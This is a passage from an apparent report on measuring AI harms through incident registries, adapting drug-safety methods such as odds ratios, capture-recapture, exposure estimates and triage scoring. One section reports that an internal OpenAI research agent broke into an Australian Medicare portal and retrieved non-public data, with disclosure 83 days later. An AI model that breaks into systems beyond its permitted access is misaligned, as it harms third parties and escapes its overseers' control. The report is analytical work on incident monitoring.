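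The triangle may not have caused the falls. Regulators often order such a study after a safety scare, so reports may have been returning to normal. Old packets without the triangle also stayed in circulation, so a year may have been too short to see the full effect. Even so, in a separate survey only 37% of people who had reported a reaction to a marked medicine said that its status had influenced them. A "report problems here" label is therefore unlikely to do much for an AI registry.

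### When silence distorts a ratio

Disproportionality analysis can survive a great deal of under-reporting, as long as the silence is spread in the right way. For the reporting odds ratio (ROR), the condition is exact. Let r be the chance that someone reports an event. The first digit after it is 1 for system A and 0 for other systems, and the second is 1 for deletions and 0 for other harms. The expected number of reports in each cell is the number of real events multiplied by that cell's r, so:

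ROR in the registry = true odds ratio × (r11 × r00) ÷ (r10 × r01)

Van der Heijden, van Puijenbroek and colleagues (2002), in *On the assessment of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting systems*, derived this result, though they wrote the last part as the fourth power of a single constant. System A's ROR is 5.08. The true odds ratio behind it depends on who reports what:

| Reporting behaviour | r11 | r10 | r01 | r00 | Factor | True odds ratio |
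|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reports equally | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 1 | 5.08 |
| System A's users report half as often | 3% | 3% | 6% | 6% | 1 | 5.08 |
| People report deletions three times as often as other harms | 18% | 6% | 18% | 6% | 1 | 5.08 |
| People report system A's deletions five times as often as anything else | 30% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 5 | 1.02 |
| People report system A's deletions a quarter as often as anything else | 1.5% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 0.25 | 20.3 |

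A general reluctance to report cancels out. So does reluctance among one system's users, or about one kind of harm. Only a habit specific to one system and one harm creates a bias. (The PRR is slightly less robust. If people started reporting all deletions three times as often, system A's PRR would fall from 4.75 to 4.23, while the ROR would stay the same.)

Chemotherapy often causes hair loss, but patients and doctors accept it as part of treatment and seldom report it. Terbinafine, an antifungal drug that people often take for unsightly nails, rarely causes hair loss, yet the Dutch drug safety centre receives relatively many reports of it. People who take a drug to look better are unlikely to accept losing hair. Similarly, users of an experimental coding agent might accept a deleted folder that users of a photo album would report.

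An analyst can't work out the four values of r from the reports alone, so they have to judge whether a specific reporting habit is likely and how strong it would have to be. Reporting habits could explain away system A's ROR only if people were about five times as likely to report its deletions as their other habits would suggest. That is plausible after a television broadcast about system A, but much less so without any publicity.

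Underreporting can hide a signal even when it doesn't bias the ROR. If everyone reported a tenth as often, the fictitious registry would hold 1,000 reports, of which 50 concern system A, 20 concern deletions and four concern both. The ROR would still be about 5, but the expected number of deletion reports about system A would be one. The lower bound of the information component would drop from 1.42 to −0.18, so the pair would no longer pass the test.

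A comparison between two biased ratios can be more reliable than either ratio. Van der Heijden and colleagues studied reports of heart failure in patients taking diuretics, which remove excess fluid from the body. The odds ratio was 1.29 for patients who weren't also taking a common type of painkiller and 3.04 for those who were. Doctors may report heart failure with diuretics unusually often or rarely. If this tendency doesn't depend on the painkiller, it changes both ratios by the same factor, and the true link is still about 2.35 times as strong with the painkiller as without it. An AI registry could likewise compare reports of deletions by system A with and without a certain plug-in, even after bad publicity about system A, provided the publicity didn't mention the plug-in.

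If a registry has data on who uses a system, it can also put a lower limit on a group's risk. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* starts from the number of reports per harmful event, including false reports. Suppose that people over 65 make up 10% of a chatbot's users but send 17.5% of the reports, which is 1.75 times their share. If they send at most 1.25 times as many reports per event as users in general, their risk is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. This result depends on the 1.25, which has to come from outside the registry. If an automated reporter posing as users over 65 pushed the real figure to 3, the limit would be 0.58, too low to show whether the group's risk is above average.

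### Asking people who didn't report

The most direct way to estimate how much goes unreported is to survey users, including those who haven't reported anything. Suppose that system A has 100,000 users and the registry contacts 2,000 of them at random. If ten say that the system deleted their data, the estimate for all users is 500 deletions, and the 40 reports represent 8% of them. Ten cases is a small number, so the true total could be anywhere from about 240 to 920, and the share reported from 4% to 17%. A larger sample would narrow this range.

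Drug companies can do something similar with sales figures. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compared spontaneous reports per 10,000 daily doses sold with reactions per 10,000 doses in a study that actively followed patients. Both methods require knowing how much a product is used, which AI registries seldom do. A survey also misses harms that people haven't noticed.

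### Comparing two registries

Capture-recapture does not require a survey. Biologists use it to estimate fish populations by catching some fish, marking them, putting them back, and later checking what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one registry holds 60 incidents from a given year, another holds 50, and 15 appear in both. The second registry therefore found 15 of the first one's 60, or 25%. If it also found 25% of all incidents, its 50 are a quarter of the total:

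Total = 60 × 50 ÷ 15 = 200

Together the registries hold 95 different incidents (60 + 50 − 15), so about 105 of the estimated 200 are missing from both. Because only 15 incidents appear in both registries, the estimated total has a range of roughly 130 to 260 from chance alone.

The larger problem is that the formula assumes an incident in one registry is no more likely than any other incident to be in the second. The AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor all depend heavily on the news, so an incident recorded in one is more likely to be recorded in the others. Suppose there were 400 incidents and newspapers covered 100 of them. Two registries that draw only on newspapers record 60 and 50 of those 100, independently of each other. About 30 will appear in both, so the formula gives 60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100. This is the number of incidents the newspapers covered, and it leaves out the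 other 300.

An estimate from such registries is therefore best treated as a minimum, but only if staff match the shared incidents correctly and the incidents are real. If staff fail to recognise five of the 15 shared incidents, the estimate rises from 200 to 300. If a program instead sends 40 invented incidents to the first registry, the estimate rises from 200 to 333. If it sends the same 40 to both, the estimate falls from 200 to 164.

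Sources that miss incidents for different reasons give a better estimate. An analyst could compare a news-based registry with court records or a company's complaint log, and could use a third source to test for some kinds of dependence between sources. Registries would also have to record which incidents appear in more than one source. Jiao and colleagues combined incidents involving children, taking 1,143 from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. They removed duplicates first, as their purpose required, so these totals can't show how many incidents the three collections shared.

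### Learning from repeat reports

A single registry can sometimes use duplicate reports to estimate how many incidents go unreported. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) develops this method for city services, where residents report problems such as fallen trees. A low count of reported trees in a district can mean that few trees fell, or that many fell and nobody reported them. The number of people who report the same tree can distinguish the two cases.

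The first report shows that a problem exists. The analyst then counts further reports of it until an inspector arrives or a fixed period ends, and divides the total by the time spent waiting:

Reporting rate = further reports ÷ days of observation, each summed over all problems

The analyst has to start counting reports after the first one, because nobody knows when the tree fell. The counting period also can't be defined to end just before the second report, because the count would then always be zero.

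Suppose a registry observes three faults for 10, 20 and 30 days after the first report of each, and receives six further reports. The rate is 6 ÷ 60, or 0.1 reports per fault per day. If people report at a constant rate, the first report of a fault arrives after ten days on average. The chance that nobody reports a fault that lasts *T* days is e^(−0.1 × *T*), so the registry would miss about 61% of faults that disappear after five days and 5% of those that last 30.

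Liu and colleagues applied the method to 223,416 requests about street trees in New York. They estimated that the first report of a dangerous tree in poor condition takes 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For root damage to pavements and sewers, which is harder to see, the delays were 111 and 221 days. People in denser, richer and whiter neighbourhoods generally reported problems faster. The method is limited because the model had to treat about two thirds of the problems as a separate group that would never receive a second report.

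The method requires people to report independently. Liu and colleagues consider it suitable for public problems and mention software bugs as a possible use. They advise against using it for private problems such as food poisoning, where the witnesses probably know one another. A chatbot that gives a whole city the wrong election date is a public problem, like a fallen tree. The advice about heart medicine is more like food poisoning, because the son and his sister probably talked before either of them reported it.

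Machine-made duplicates would badly distort the result. If a program adds 54 copies to the six genuine repeats, the rate rises from 0.1 to 1 a day. The average delay then appears to fall from ten days to one, and the chance of missing a five-day fault appears to fall from 61% to 0.7%. The registry would conclude that it hears of almost everything, when the copies have in fact hidden how often real people report. The researchers used anonymous caller identities from the city's parks department to remove repeat calls from one person, but this method would not catch a program with 54 accounts. Several honest users who run the same scanner cause the same error.

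### What the news leaves out

An incident enters a news-based registry only if someone tells a journalist about it and the journalist finds it worth publishing. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database and found between one and 58 reports on each. They warn that sampling bias heavily affects any statistics from the database.

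Journalists tend to report sudden events with an identifiable victim. Among 1,331 incidents involving children, Jiao and colleagues found four times as many cases of sexualisation, often through fake nude images, as of addiction or compulsive use, but they caution against concluding that sexualisation is the greater problem. Emotional dependence on a chatbot, or gradual persuasion by one, develops in private over months and rarely produces a single event that anyone could report. A chatbot's wrong answer to a homework question doesn't make the news either. Only six incidents were coded mainly as misinformation that harmed an individual child, which seems very few given how many children ask chatbots for help with schoolwork.

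Language probably also affects which incidents get recorded. The AI Incident Database has its Kosovo entries because Atherton searched the local press. Other countries may have just as many incidents but no entries because no editor has searched their newspapers. Automated translation should make such searches easier, but they will still miss incidents that the local press didn't cover.

This selection causes a bias that the odds ratio can't remove. If newspapers only covered famous companies more, or deaths more than financial losses, the effect would cancel out. But a newspaper may be especially likely to run a story that links a famous chatbot to a teenager's death, while ignoring the same chatbot's mistakes about tax and a similar death linked to an obscure app. That makes the famous chatbot's r11 too high, and so its odds ratio for deaths is also too high.

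### What companies keep to themselves

Companies could fill many of these gaps, since they hold complaints and logs that no journalist sees, but few do so in public. The AI Incident Database began recording official responses from developers and deployers in 2023, and Richards and colleagues found that only 5.8% of new incidents since then had one.

McGregor, who blames underreporting on fear of lawsuits, pointed in June 2026 to recent cases that have made this fear more reasonable. In March a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits awaiting the outcome. Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, had settled a case over a teenager's suicide. Legal fear came up in fewer than a third of the studies of health professionals, but unlike a company reporting an AI incident, a doctor who reports a side effect is usually describing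 someone else's product.

McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn the lessons into engineering requirements without adding to their liability. This could make products safer, but it would not help outsiders count the incidents. The explanation that companies fear lawsuits rests on McGregor's eight years of running the database, not on a survey of companies, and that fear is hard to tell apart from other reasons for delay.

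A 2026 breach of an Australian government website illustrates the difficulty. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) takes its timeline from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data, although OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. The company told the government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach.

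Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI recorded what its agent had done, and that part of the delay can be explained without fear of lawsuits. The remaining 29 days are harder to interpret. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that cites the company's own account, reports that OpenAI wanted to complete its investigation first and now accepts that it should have shared its early findings sooner. That may be the whole explanation, or legal caution may also have contributed.

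None of the methods above would have revealed this incident. No user could have answered a survey about it or sent a repeat report, and no newspaper knew of it, so the only evidence was in the company's logs and possibly the government's. Australia now plans to make companies report such breaches, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026).

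OpenAI's email also went unseen for almost 36 hours. The company sent it to an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, provides for security tips from the public, and staff checked that inbox once a day. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the Prime Minister's office heard about it nine days after the email was sent.

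## Is a system more dangerous, or only more used?

Even if a registry received a report of every incident, those reports alone couldn't show whether AI was becoming more dangerous, because they wouldn't measure how much people were using it. According to *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), reports of AI misuse in the AI Incident Database, particularly for scams and disinformation, have risen eightfold since 2022. But the use of such tools also grew enormously in those years, and Atherton told Booth that the overall rise in incidents partly reflects closer media attention.

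A count of reports is the product of three quantities:

Reports = use × harm per use × chance that someone reports the harm

Suppose that over ten weeks people gave system A a million tasks involving their files, that it deleted data in one task out of 1,500, and that 6% of the victims reported it. The result is the 40 reports from the earlier examples. In the next ten weeks the registry receives 80, for which there are several possible explanations:

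| Explanation | Tasks | Tasks that delete data | Chance of a report | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ten weeks | 1 million | 1 in 1,500 | 6% | 40 |
| People use it more | 2 million | 1 in 1,500 | 6% | 80 |
| It became more dangerous | 1 million | 1 in 750 | 6% | 80 |
| A broadcast prompted more reports | 1 million | 1 in 1,500 | 12% | 80 |
| It became safer but much more popular | 4 million | 1 in 3,000 | 6% | 80 |

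In the last row each task is half as risky as before, yet twice as many people lose data.

Disproportionality analysis avoids the question because it compares shares of reports, so use cancels out. But if every system became twice as dangerous in every way, no PRR would change. With an estimate of exposure, a registry can find out whether a fix worked or whether a whole class of products is improving. It also has to choose a unit of exposure, such as users or tasks. If system A's users double and each gives it three times as many tasks, deletions per user triple while deletions per task stay the same.

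### Turning a count into a question

Mengesha and colleagues developed a method for estimating exposure from public data. The analyst first writes a question that specifies the subject, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe. For system A, the analyst could ask, "Of the tasks that people give to system A (subject) with permission to delete files (opportunity), how many destroy data the user wanted to keep (risk event) in each ten-week period (timeframe)?"

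The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure separately for two periods, using the best evidence available. There are four tiers:

1. Direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as compulsory crash reports.
2. A combination of partial sources, such as surveys, web traffic and company statements.
3. A plausible range from experts.
4. Abstention, if the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

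Incident databases provide a minimum for the harm, and the weaker of the two estimates determines the confidence in the result. Dividing the growth in harm by the growth in exposure gives the change in harm per use, which leads to one of four labels:

| Label | Exposure | Harm per use | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising | Act urgently |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling | Keep monitoring closely |
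| Concentrating | Falling | Rising | Protect the people still at risk |
| Receding | Falling | Falling | Continue as before |

Trends are easier to estimate than totals because a constant error cancels out. If 6% of victims report in both periods, reports grow at the same rate as deletions. A report flood removes this advantage because it changes the ratio of reports to harm between periods.

### Chatbots and self-harm

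The study's main example is conversations in which US users seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues wanted to know how many of these conversations there were, in 2024 and in 2025, where the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

There is no public count of these conversations. In October 2025, OpenAI said that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied this percentage to their estimate of weekly US users of all chatbots, which rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They also used OpenAI's published ratings of its models' answers in such conversations to estimate that 60% of answers were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

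| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | about 3 times |
| Conversations that the chatbot handled badly | 2.4 million | 4 million | about 1.7 times |
| Harm per use | 60% | 33% | roughly 0.57 times (1.7 ÷ 3) |

(The fraction appears upside down in the paper, as 3 ÷ 1.7, but the conclusion is correct.) The label is therefore "mitigating", even though chatbots handled 1.6 million more of these conversations badly in 2025 than in 2024.

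Estimated harm per use fell from 60% to 20% to 8% during 2025, so the annual figure of 33% doesn't describe any single month. A rough monthly calculation with the same assumptions gives about 650,000 badly handled conversations in July 2025 and about 130,000 in December. The December figure is close to that for January 2024, when chatbots had a seventh as many users. If the assumptions hold, total harm rose from 2024 to 2025 but was probably well below its peak by the end of 2025.

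Some of the assumptions are weak. The 0.15% figure and the user numbers affect harm and exposure alike, so they largely cancel out of harm per use. The improvement therefore depends almost entirely on OpenAI's ratings of its own models. OpenAI rated them on conversations it described as challenging. The models may have done better in ordinary conversations, in which case the totals in the millions are too high.

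Mengesha and colleagues also applied the ratings to every other chatbot, even though OpenAI's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years. Google had released no comparable figures for Gemini by May 2026. Companion apps such as Character.AI may have improved less. They are popular with teenagers, and most of the high-profile deaths have involved teenagers. Their characters also tend to agree with the user.

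Incident reports contributed almost nothing to the estimates. The OECD's monitor had 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and articles about general trends. The AI Incident Database had two matching incidents for 2024. The method infers a trend from incidents alone only if there are at least three in each period.

Mengesha and colleagues rate their confidence as medium. They assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, then simulated many combinations. This gave a weight of 58.6% to "mitigating", 31.6% to "unclassifiable" and 9.8% to "escalating". Under the same assumptions, the chance that harm per use fell is about 82%. This is higher than 58.6% because the method moves weight to "unclassifiable" when the simulations disagree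 about the direction of a trend. All these percentages depend on the factors of two and 1.5, which are rough guesses.

### Questions the method couldn't answer

Three of the other examples ended in abstention:

- **AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms.** Verizon's annual reports show data breaches at such firms falling from 117 to 50, while breaches across the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The fall probably reflects changes in which organisations supplied data to Verizon. Nobody counts the attacks that failed.
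- **Wrongful arrests after a false facial recognition match.** The American Civil Liberties Union has documented about two cases a year. Seven US federal agencies ran about 60,000 searches over several years, but most police searches are by state and local forces, which publish no complete count.
- **Investment scams that use deepfakes.** Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose from about 48,000 to 73,000 between 2024 and 2025. The number of people whom scammers approached probably rose too, perhaps faster, but no source measures it well enough to compare.

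Two of the three involve deliberate harm, for which exposure is especially hard to estimate because attackers don't report how often they try. Nobody can count all the scam calls that use a cloned voice, whereas a company can count the conversations on its own chatbot. This gap is serious because scams were the largest group in Atherton's summer batch of incidents.

### Doses and miles

Drug safety has better denominators than AI incident reporting. Companies know how many doses they sell, and health services record prescriptions and vaccinations. These figures are imperfect, since a patient may collect a medicine and never take it, but each dose of a vaccine carries a similar opportunity for harm. A chatbot conversation may concern a recipe or a suicidal crisis, so the total number of conversations is a poor basis for estimating the risk of either.

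Driverless cars are the closest thing to this in AI. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage each year, with penalties for those that don't. For the whole United States, Mengesha and colleagues combined the federal crash reports with estimates of distance:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash reports | 537 | 1,021 | 1.9 times |
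| Miles driven | 57 million | 187 million | 3.3 times |
| Reports per million miles | 9.4 | 5.5 | 0.58 times |

Here "mitigating" received a weight of 91%, but the mileage for 2025 is an estimate. Mengesha and colleagues derived it from Waymo's public milestones and an assumed Waymo share of all driverless miles. They averaged the shares from two sources, 49% and 68%. The rate for 2025 would be about 4.3 reports per million miles with a 49% share and about 7.3 with a 68% share, so it falls in both cases.

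Dividing by miles driven doesn't correct a poor count of incidents. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compared driverless car incidents in the AI Incident Database with California's mandatory collision reports, month by month from 2019 to early 2025. The correlation was only 0.12, where 1 would mean the two moved together perfectly. The database's incident count stayed flat while mileage grew, so the rate per mile declined, but a trend at least that strong would occur by chance about 27% of the time.

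A rate per mile doesn't show which company's cars are safer either. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, point out that one company may drive on easier roads or in better weather than another, and that some companies detect more of their own crashes. Severe crashes are so rare that demonstrating a difference takes hundreds of millions of miles. The same problems would affect a comparison of two coding agents if one mostly worked on test projects and the other on people's only copies of their files.

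### Testing after every report

A registry can sometimes manage without total usage. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* compares shares of reports with shares of users, which requires only percentages. But reports arrive continuously and staff want to know about a problem as soon as possible, so they have reason to test the data repeatedly. If an ordinary test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, running it ten times at even intervals as the data grow raises that chance to about 19%, and continuing to check forever will eventually produce a false alarm.

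One solution is to treat the test as a betting game. Take the chatbot from the earlier example, where people over 65 make up 10% of the users and the registry assumes that they are at most 25% readier to report than users in general. Without any extra harm, they should then send at most 12.5% of the reports. An imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets that the next report will come from someone over 65. With one possible size of bet, such a report multiplies the gambler's money by 1.875, and any other report multiplies it by 0.875. If older users send exactly 12.5% of the reports, the game is fair:

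0.125 × 1.875 + 0.875 × 0.875 = 1

In a fair game, the chance of ever turning one dollar into 100 is at most 1%, however long the gambler plays. The registry can therefore check after every report and raise an alarm when the gambler reaches 100 dollars. If it runs one game for each of ten groups, the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%. If older users actually send 30% of the reports, the gambler typically reaches 100 dollars after about 50 reports. The published version also adjusts the size of the bets as reports arrive.

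The first test case used VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. The betting test checked for groups whose share of the reports was more than twice their share of the people vaccinated, according to official figures. Out of 29 groups by age and sex, it flagged men aged 18 to 29 first, on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports. It flagged boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. Later studies confirmed that young men were the most affected group. But the test had the benefit of hindsight because it covered only myocarditis. A registry would first have needed a reason to suspect that harm.

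The second case used US mortgage data from 2019 and simulated complaints from rejected applicants in 115 groups. With a low threshold of 1.2 times a group's share of applicants, the betting test raised its first alarm after about 400 to 640 reports on average. The groups it flagged were really 65 to 70% more likely than average to be refused a loan despite having healthy finances. The results were worse when applicants with the weakest finances complained most, as a faster, approximate test with a threshold of 1.6 flagged groups whose true risk was on average only 5% above normal.

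The mathematical guarantee covers only shares of reports, so any conclusion about harm still depends on the assumed 25%, which a flood from one group can make false. Suppose older users suffer no extra harm and send 100 of 1,000 reports. If a program posing as older users files another 29, their share rises above 12.5%. If the game begins with eight false reports in a row, they turn one dollar into more than 100. The test would be working correctly, since older users would be over-represented among the reports, but the alarm would not be evidence of harm.

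A flood of reports can also hide a real problem. Suppose older users send 300 of 1,000 reports. If a program then files 1,400 more while posing as younger users, the older users' share falls from 30% back to 12.5%, and the gambler's money stops growing.

The groups compared can also be versions of a product, as when a drug regulator compares batches of a medicine. In the earlier example, version 4 of system C accounted for eight of the system's 16 deletion reports. If that version handled 20% of the system's tasks, its 50% share of the reports is 2.5 times its share of the tasks. The developer could disclose the 20% without revealing the total number of tasks.

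### What developers publish

Most public usage figures are totals, such as weekly users and daily messages for ChatGPT and monthly users for Gemini. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish some enforcement figures, including Anthropic's count of banned accounts and both companies' counts of reports to the US clearing house for child abuse material.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) combined such figures with lawsuits, incidents from the AI Incident Database and companies' spending on AI. Between 2023 and 2025, its index of incidents rose 3.8-fold and its index of use 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. When any one source was left out, the fall was between 69% and 89%. Trout works for a company that insures AI agents and so has a commercial interest in how risky they appear.

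The fall also depends heavily on which two figures an analyst compares. Incidents in the AI Incident Database fell by 91% relative to business spending on AI models over the two years. OpenAI's moderation figures fell by only 12.5% relative to ChatGPT messages between 2024 and 2025. Neither comparison measures harm per use well. Spending can rise without creating new opportunities for a particular harm, and moderation figures rise when a company searches harder for abuse, including abuse it stops before it causes harm. Trout and colleagues consider the direction of the trend robust but say the data don't support stronger claims.

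To answer a specific question, a registry would need figures much more closely tied to the harm. For file deletion, it would need the number of tasks in which an agent had permission to delete files, by version and week. For self-harm, it would need the number of relevant conversations by age group and model, and the share that the model handled badly, defined the same way each time. OpenAI gave some of its figures as charts and relative changes, which is one reason Mengesha and colleagues had to reconstruct so much.

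Developers can produce at least some usage data. Anthropic has a system called Clio that groups Claude conversations by topic to show how people use the model. Outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence such as public posts. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) cite an analysis of a Reddit forum about ChatGPT in which posts about therapy, companionship and emotional support grew substantially after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. They note that without usage data, nobody can tell from such posts how common these uses are.

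The reasons developers withhold the rest must partly be inferred. Competitors could use detailed figures to see which products are growing and where, and a breakdown of sensitive conversations by age raises privacy concerns. McGregor blames fear of lawsuits for unreported incidents, and the same fear probably discourages developers from releasing these figures. OpenAI has also warned that rare events are hard to measure and that small changes in method can greatly alter the result.

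But withholding usage figures can also hurt a company that is open about its failures. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which collects public reports of AI agent failures, notes that vendors with mature disclosure programmes become more visible in its counts, and warns against using those counts to estimate any vendor's risk. A vendor with a low rate of harm could correct the impression by publishing its usage figures. One with a high rate has little reason to publish, so voluntary figures will tend to come from companies that look good in them. Lin and colleagues observe that the operator usually holds the most complete exposure data and also has an interest in the result.

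## Which reports should people read first?

All the methods described so far still need people to read the reports behind a flag, compare suspected duplicates and decide whether a surge looks like publicity or a fault. The fictitious registry receives 1,000 reports a week and its staff can read 200, so they must choose which to read now, which to leave for later and which never to open. Doctors call this choice triage, and drug agencies have borrowed the word.

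Suppose that 50 of the week's 1,000 reports matter, meaning that reading them would change what the registry does. Staff who read 200 reports at random will find about ten of them. If they could recognise all 50 in advance, they could read them in a quarter of the time.

### From 1.8 million reports to 26 changes

Staff at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) don't begin by reading individual reports. They screen statistical summaries of the reactions that people have reported with each substance, and turn to the reports themselves when a pair of drug and reaction looks interesting. Figures from EMA for 2025 show how the material narrows:

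| Stage | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Reports on medicines already on the market | 1,765,581 |
| Statistical summaries, covering 2,799 substances | 14,555 |
| Potential signals that EMA reviewed in detail | 1,201 |
| Confirmed signals that the safety committee assessed | 60 |
| Signals that led to a change in the product information | 26 |

Of the 1,201 potential signals, EMA closed 894 without validating them, kept 99 under observation, was still working on 175 and sent the rest to the committee. The committee also received signals from member states. The 26 changes include ones for blood cancers with clozapine, a schizophrenia drug, and eyelash growth with afatinib, a cancer drug. The committee considered routine monitoring sufficient for 12 signals, and 21 were still open at the end of the year. The remaining signal, about older people who needed hospital treatment after a chikungunya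 vaccine, led to a formal EU review.

That is one change for about every 68,000 reports. The ratio is rough, because a signal can draw on reports from earlier years and about a third of EMA's potential signals came from other sources, mainly the medical literature. The unread reports were still useful because they supplied the expected counts that make an unusual pair stand out.

The number of potential signals EMA reviews fell from 1,888 in 2020 to 1,201 in 2025, while the share that went on to the committee stayed at roughly 3%. If better screening had removed only weak potential signals, that share should have risen. EMA may now be screening out some strong ones too, or there may be fewer new problems to find.

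Asking drug companies to do the first screening has produced few confirmed signals in Europe. Between February 2018 and December 2025, companies sent the European authorities 61 separate notifications of signals. The authorities considered 13 of them valid and confirmed one. A pilot scheme in which companies searched EudraVigilance for signals about selected substances has ended. An AI registry that asked developers to screen complaints about their own products might get similarly poor results.

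### Putting grave events first

The simplest rule is to read the most serious reports first. In Europe, companies and national authorities have 15 days to submit a report of a serious reaction and 90 days for any other. In 2025 companies submitted 96.9% of serious reports and 80.4% of the others on time.

Severity also matters because statistics work badly for very rare events. *Trust but Verify*, by Ball, Talal and colleagues, gives the example of natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug. Doctors attributed a brain infection called PML to it after only a few cases, because the infection is so rare and the drug could plausibly weaken the body's defences against it. Waiting for many reports would have delayed this finding. An AI registry could likewise list a few kinds of events, such as a death after a chatbot's advice or an agent breaking into another organisation's computers, and send every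 report of them straight to a person.

Tight deadlines may make reports less complete. Bergvall, Norén and Lindquist (2013), in *vigiGrade*, found that drug reports had become less complete over the decades, and suggested investigating whether the focus on deadlines had contributed. Someone with 15 days to file may not wait for the hospital to answer a question. A registry can avoid some of this problem by accepting a short first report and asking for the rest later.

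### Scoring a report by what it contains

Bergvall and colleagues work at the Uppsala Monitoring Centre. Their vigiGrade score measures how much useful information a report contains. It starts at 1, and each missing item reduces it by a fixed percentage:

| Missing information | Reduction for each item |
|---|---|
| Time from start of treatment to reaction | 50% |
| Reason for treatment, outcome, patient's sex, patient's age | 30% |
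| Dose, country, type of reporter, type of report, comments | 10% |

The reductions multiply, so a report missing both the time to reaction and the dose scores 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and a report with none of the information scores 0.07. Vague information lowers the score less than missing information does. For example, giving "adult" instead of an exact age reduces the score by 10%. If a report names several drugs or reactions, the program averages the scores of the drug-reaction pairs.

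The score doesn't measure how strongly a report implicates the drug. If the dates show that a rash began before the patient took the first tablet, the report still gets full marks for timing, because an assessor needs to know that. The program also doesn't search the written account, so a date that appears only there doesn't count. Software can now recover some of this information. The FDA, for example, already uses it to extract patients' ages.

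Bergvall and colleagues called a report well documented if it scored above 0.8 for completeness. Only 13% of the 3.3 million reports that entered VigiBase between January 2007 and January 2012 met that threshold. The share was 24% for reports from physicians and 4% for reports from consumers. Reading the most complete reports first would therefore push patients' reports to the back of the queue, and would probably do the same to ordinary users' reports in an AI registry.

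Consumers can write good reports. In Denmark and Norway, more than 60% of consumer reports were well documented, a higher share than for physicians there. Denmark had an easy-to-use online form that focused on the essential facts. The countries with the best documentation scores also contacted reporters again when a first report lacked information, so a high score often meant that someone had followed up with the reporter.

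The score has also helped find systematic errors. In 2011 the average for US reports dropped from 0.45 to 0.30 because the reports had begun to give the unit of age in the wrong format, so patients' ages no longer registered. An AI registry could watch for reports about one system suddenly becoming much more complete, which might mean that an automated reporter had started writing them.

### Ranking pairs instead of reports

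A complete report may still describe a well-known side effect or a coincidence. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre therefore uses completeness as one ingredient of vigiRank, a program that ranks pairs of drug and reaction. It considers five things:

- how many reports are well documented, here with a completeness score of at least 0.9
- how many arrived in the last three years
- whether people report the pair disproportionately often
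- how many reports include a written account
- how many countries report the pair more often than expected

The program converts each of these into points and adds them to a starting value of −3.45 to get a total, *x*. The score is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*)). *vigiRank for statistical signal detection in pharmacovigilance* (Caster, Sandberg and colleagues, 2017) gives a fictional example of a pair with eight reports. Three are well documented, three are recent, three include a written account, and four countries report the pair more often than expected. The pair is also disproportionate, and its total is −1.45, which gives a score of 0.19. The maximum is 0.34. A pair whose only strength is disproportionality scores only 0.023, so a high ratio alone barely moves a pair up the list.

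To test the program in real work, staff ranked pairs in May 2014 and assessed them from the top down. They considered only new drugs, pairs with at most 30 reports from at least two countries, and reactions on a list of "critical terms" that can indicate serious illness. Caster and colleagues compared the results with those from 2009 to 2013, when staff had assessed similar pairs as soon as the lower bound of the information component first rose above zero:

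| | Lower bound of the IC, 2009–2013 | vigiRank, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that staff assessed | 1,592 | 194 |
| Pairs that experts then examined in depth | 215 | 18 |
| Signals | 19 | 6 |
| Assessments per signal | 84 | 32 |

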